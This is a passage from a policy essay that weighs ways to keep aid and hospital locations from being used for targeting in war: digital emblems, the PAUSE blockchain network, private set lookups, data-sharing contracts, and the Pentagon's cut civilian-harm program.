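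None of this is ready for use yet. The IETF group planned to finish reviewing its requirements by the end of November 2025, according to the group history in IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, but was still revising them in July 2026. That month the ICRC launched a second phase of the project with partners including Switzerland and Microsoft, as the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026) reports. A technical report from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is due in January 2028, according to its *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*. States would then have to decide how to add the emblem to the law of war.

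A version for physical objects would be more relevant to bombing. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes a signal that autonomous weapons could read. It also notes that a drone with poor communications might turn away from a marked target without telling its operators. Operators would then be unaware of any misuse of the emblem, and researchers of any hospital it had saved.

### PAUSE and records that nobody can erase

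*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) proposes a network called PAUSE that covers physical sites. Hospitals, aid groups and civilians would send reports in a standard format called Whiteflag. A blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, would store the messages. AI would combine them with other sources and estimate how far to trust each one. Armies could load the results into their own systems.

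PAUSE mostly addresses the problem of messages not being delivered. It might also discourage hostile use, because an army could not plausibly deny that a message had been on the record. Encryption lets a hospital choose who can read its message, but the hospital cannot control how they use the information. Devitt and colleagues acknowledge that knowing where protected sites are achieves little if an army does not intend to spare them.

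A blockchain's permanent record conflicts with what the emblem's designers want. A charity that gives up a warehouse can only add a message cancelling its original message, and both stay on the record with their dates. Anyone who can read them learns exactly when the building's status changed, which OCHA tries to blur with its regular clean-ups. If an encryption key leaks years later, old messages become readable too.

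One of the proposal's own examples shows a risk that the system could be used to find targets. An aid organisation uses PAUSE to choose between three roads for a convoy to a hospital. The PAUSE map shows armed groups in two areas near the roads, and anonymous reports from people nearby help the organisation judge which roads the groups are closest to. An air force could use the same map to look for those groups. The designers could reduce the risk by giving militaries only the reports about protected sites, but militaries would then have less reason to join.

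Whiteflag has reached level 5 on the nine-level technical readiness scale, so it works in tests but still needs trials in realistic operations. The planned Human Security Information System, which USAID was developing, was the closest thing to PAUSE in practice. The US government closed USAID in 2025, and there appears to be no public record of the system entering service.

### Asking about one place at a time

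A cryptographic lookup would let an army check whether a protected site is near an aim point without receiving the list of protected sites. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, could hold the list and answer these queries without seeing the aim points, which an army would be unlikely to share.

Both sides first divide the map into numbered squares. The exchange then has four steps:

1. OCHA takes every square within 500 metres of a protected site, scrambles its number with a secret key, and gives the army the scrambled list.
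2. The army scrambles the number of its target square with its own key and sends the result to OCHA.
3. OCHA scrambles that result again with its key and sends it back.
4. The army removes its own scrambling and looks for the result in OCHA's list. A match means that a protected site is near.

This works because the order of the two keys makes no difference. In a common version, scrambling means raising a number to a secret power, and (x^a)^b equals (x^b)^a. If OCHA scrambled the squares with a public formula instead of a secret key, the army could apply the formula to every square and compare the results. An area of 100 by 100 kilometres has only a million 100-metre squares, which a laptop could process in seconds. Because OCHA keeps its key secret, the army needs its help for each question, and OCHA can limit the number of questions.

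Google has used a related method to check whether people's passwords have leaked. Nobody appears to have published a trial with a no-strike list.

An army could still work out the list by asking enough evenly spaced questions, as it could with a cell inside the army. Each question covers a circle of about 0.79 square kilometres, but the circles must overlap to leave no gaps, so on a square grid each one adds about half a square kilometre. Covering an area of 100 by 100 kilometres would therefore take about 20,000 questions. A quota of one question for each of the roughly 13,500 American strikes in Iran would cover 6,750 square kilometres, or about two-thirds of that area.

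| Search radius | Questions needed for 100 × 100 km | Share covered by 13,500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 80,000 | 17% |
| 500 m | 20,000 | 68% |
| 1 km | 5,000 | All |

This is more serious in a smaller war zone. Iran is about 165 times larger than this area, so 13,500 questions would cover less than half a percent of the country, though an army would start with the cities. Gaza is only about 365 square kilometres, and 730 questions would cover all of it.

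A positive answer places the site somewhere in the circle. Each well-chosen question after that can roughly halve the area, so about 13 more would locate a single site to within a ten-metre square. If OCHA also gave the distance to the site, its answers would be more useful, because planners need that distance to choose a weapon. But three questions from different points would then usually be enough to locate the site.

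OCHA could slow the search by delaying its answers, but they would still have to arrive in time to be useful in the war. A system that answered 1,000 questions a day, enough to keep pace with the first day in Iran, would let an army cover the whole area in 20 days. A crew about to fire needs an answer within seconds, and gets none if its data link has failed, as the gunship's had at Kunduz.

Access logs could help expose misuse because an army searching for hospitals would ask about different places than an army checking its targets. Real targets cluster around bases and front lines, while a search would cover even farmland at regular intervals. But OCHA cannot see this pattern if it cannot read the questions, and the emblem raises the same conflict between secrecy and accountability. The army could keep a readable log for an inspector to open after an agreed time, though this would deter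 misuse only if somebody outside the chain of command could search the log.

A rule could also allow questions only about proposed strikes and require an officer's signature and a target number on each question. An inspector could then compare the questions with the strikes that followed. The comparison would be imperfect, because even an honest army will ask about many targets that it then decides not to strike, sometimes because of the answer. An army could also invent targets, but inventing 20,000 convincing target files takes much more work than running a program that asks 20,000 questions.

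The best reply is probably that most protected sites, like the school in Minab, are publicly known. OCHA could give armies the full list of public sites, which planners would find far more useful than a lookup, and keep the lookup for places that depend on concealment, such as clinics in caves. An army that got a positive answer with no public site nearby would still learn that a hidden one is there, but planners need to know that much to spare it.

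Lookups slow hostile use and target finding but do not prevent them. They also add a step where delivery can fail, and they do not address the clearance effect, in which a planner may take "no match" as permission to strike.

### Contracts with armies and suppliers

Contracts can forbid uses of data that software cannot prevent. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which coordinates the main aid organisations, advises them to agree in each country on how sensitive different kinds of data are and who may see each kind. When one organisation gives data to another, a separate agreement can set the purpose, the deletion date and any limits on passing the data on. An agreement covering a hospital's coordinates might allow an army to use them only for deconfliction and forbid it to share them with allies.

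These agreements can address hostile use and target finding, but only if the recipient signs and complies. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Bangladesh had given Myanmar the names of at least 830,000 Rohingya refugees to check who could return. The UN refugee agency had helped collect the data. Many of the refugees had fled Myanmar's army, and Human Rights Watch found that they had not given informed consent to the transfer. The agency disputed this, saying it had explained the purpose and asked for consent. Once Myanmar had the names, the agency had no practical way to get them back.

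Technology companies have more leverage because they can switch off a service. In August 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers, and that officers had used them to prepare air strikes. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Its review found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and on 25 September the company said it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

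Microsoft enforced its terms against an army at war, but the enforcement had limits. It acted after journalists had found the problem, and its earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence of a breach. Microsoft said it did not look at customers' content, so it relied on its own business records. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the August story, weeks before Microsoft acted. A company that withdraws its servers cannot delete copies of the data that an army holds elsewhere, and the Israeli military had other suppliers, including Amazon.

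The recordings came from surveillance, not from a system for protecting civilians. No supplier is publicly known to have cut off an army for misusing protective data. Cutting off an army could also hurt the civilians the data is meant to protect. If Palantir disabled a program that showed both targets and hospitals, planners would lose the hospital locations too and might keep bombing with older maps. A contract could require the supplier to leave the protective functions running, if they can work without the rest of the software.

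### The Pentagon's civilian-harm offices

The Pentagon's main attempt at an institutional limit, the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022, relied on people. It listed 133 actions under 11 objectives. The plan created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train staff and study incidents, and the wider program placed staff at every combatant command to advise commanders, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC). *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the plan also called for mapping the presence of civilians in real time.

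The program addressed non-delivery by bringing information about civilians closer to targeting. It also addressed the clearance effect, because some of the staff acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes. It was not meant to stop an army from misusing that information.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. A shared database on civilian harm was due to begin operating that October. Progress had been slow even before the cuts. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which actions.

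In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders whether to cut 65% of the civilian-protection program's staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the program. Nine chose the 65% cut, the mildest option, while two rejected all three and asked to keep everything, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). By the start of the Iran war, the program had shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some part-time. CENTCOM had wanted to keep its 16 staff and said it needed at least nine, but it was left with one. Admiral Cooper, its commander, gave the original number as ten, and the published accounts do not explain the difference.

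In May 2026 the inspector general reported that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives and had stopped funding the database. As a result, the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The inspector general recommended a plan to ensure compliance, but the Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that one was needed. Wes Bryant, the former head of harm assessments at the center, called the report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026).

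Software has taken over some of the work. The center built a tool on Maven that shows commanders more about the civilians in an area. It also developed an AI assistant that cut the time for civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The Intercept gives no figure for the assistant's accuracy. The remaining staff could cover far more targets if the assistant misses as few civilians as a person would, but if it misses more, it could clear bad strikes faster.

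The Pentagon may now restore part of the program. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, proposed having 70 full-time staff and moving the center from the Army to the Joint Staff. The commanders also supported this.

### What Congress and the UN could add

The center has some legal protection because a law passed for the 2023 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to operate it. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal parts of the law, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Congress had not done so a year later, and Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leadership that it was breaking the law by defunding the work. But requiring the center to exist does not ensure that it can do its job. Bryant said that officials had kept a remnant of it mostly so they could claim to be following the law. Congress could set a minimum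 number of staff or require the Pentagon to report how often the center's staff had objected to a strike.

The three main AI bills in Congress that Transformer described in December 2026 would regulate companies that develop the most powerful models, not how an army handles a list of hospitals.

The UN talks are also only partly relevant. Governments meeting in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported, but left open whether the rules would be binding. Such rules could require a weapon to recognise protected sites, but they would probably not cover an officer who uses a charity's notification to find a target and personally approves the strike.

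A multinational group of governments working on civilian protection met at NATO headquarters in September 2026. The United States had co-founded the effort but sent no delegation, according to Allam and Rose (2026) in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

### Independent staff or separate data

Staff inside the targeting process, unlike a separate database, can ask why the pictures of a target are seven years old, notice that a supposed barracks has a playground, or object when a commander treats a low casualty estimate as permission to strike. These checks take time. At the average pace of the first 38 days in Iran, about 340 targets a day, CENTCOM's original 16 people would have had about 23 minutes of staff time per target if all of them worked an eight-hour shift every day. Nine people would have had about 13 minutes, and one person less than a minute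 and a half.

It is less clear how independent such staff can be. CENTCOM's leaders defended the program by telling Hegseth's office that it improved precision and made their forces "more lethal". That was a sensible argument to put to Hegseth, and it may have been true. An analyst who knows how families in a district behave can also help a planner identify fighters. Embedded staff therefore do little to limit target finding, and a commander who trusts them may approve more strikes.

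Staff outside the commands are more independent but can lack access. When the center tried to examine strikes from the 2025 campaign in Yemen, it was "boxed out", a defence official told The Intercept. The Pentagon could combine access with independence by putting analysts in the targeting cell but having the center hire and promote them. The analysts would also need the power to delay a strike until a senior officer overruled them in writing. Defense One's account of Colby's proposal mentions no such power.

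Nobody has published figures showing how many strikes the staff stopped or changed. The commanders' support is fairly good evidence that the program was useful, because they have little reason to defend an office that only gets in their way. It is weaker evidence that the program saved civilians. The Pentagon acknowledged that its 2025 campaign in Yemen killed 153 civilians, but that toll cannot show what the cuts did, because most of the civilians died in two strikes and the program was only starting to shrink at the time.

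One clear advantage of separate data is that an outside organisation can maintain it. Hegseth could cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff and its database, but not OCHA's list. An army that wants to bomb hospitals will also appoint civilian-harm staff who don't object, so a hospital facing such an army gains more by withholding its location, if the location is still secret. With an army that mostly means to comply, staff with enough time and the authority to stop a strike are probably the better safeguard, because the military may already have the protective information, as it did at Minab and Kunduz.
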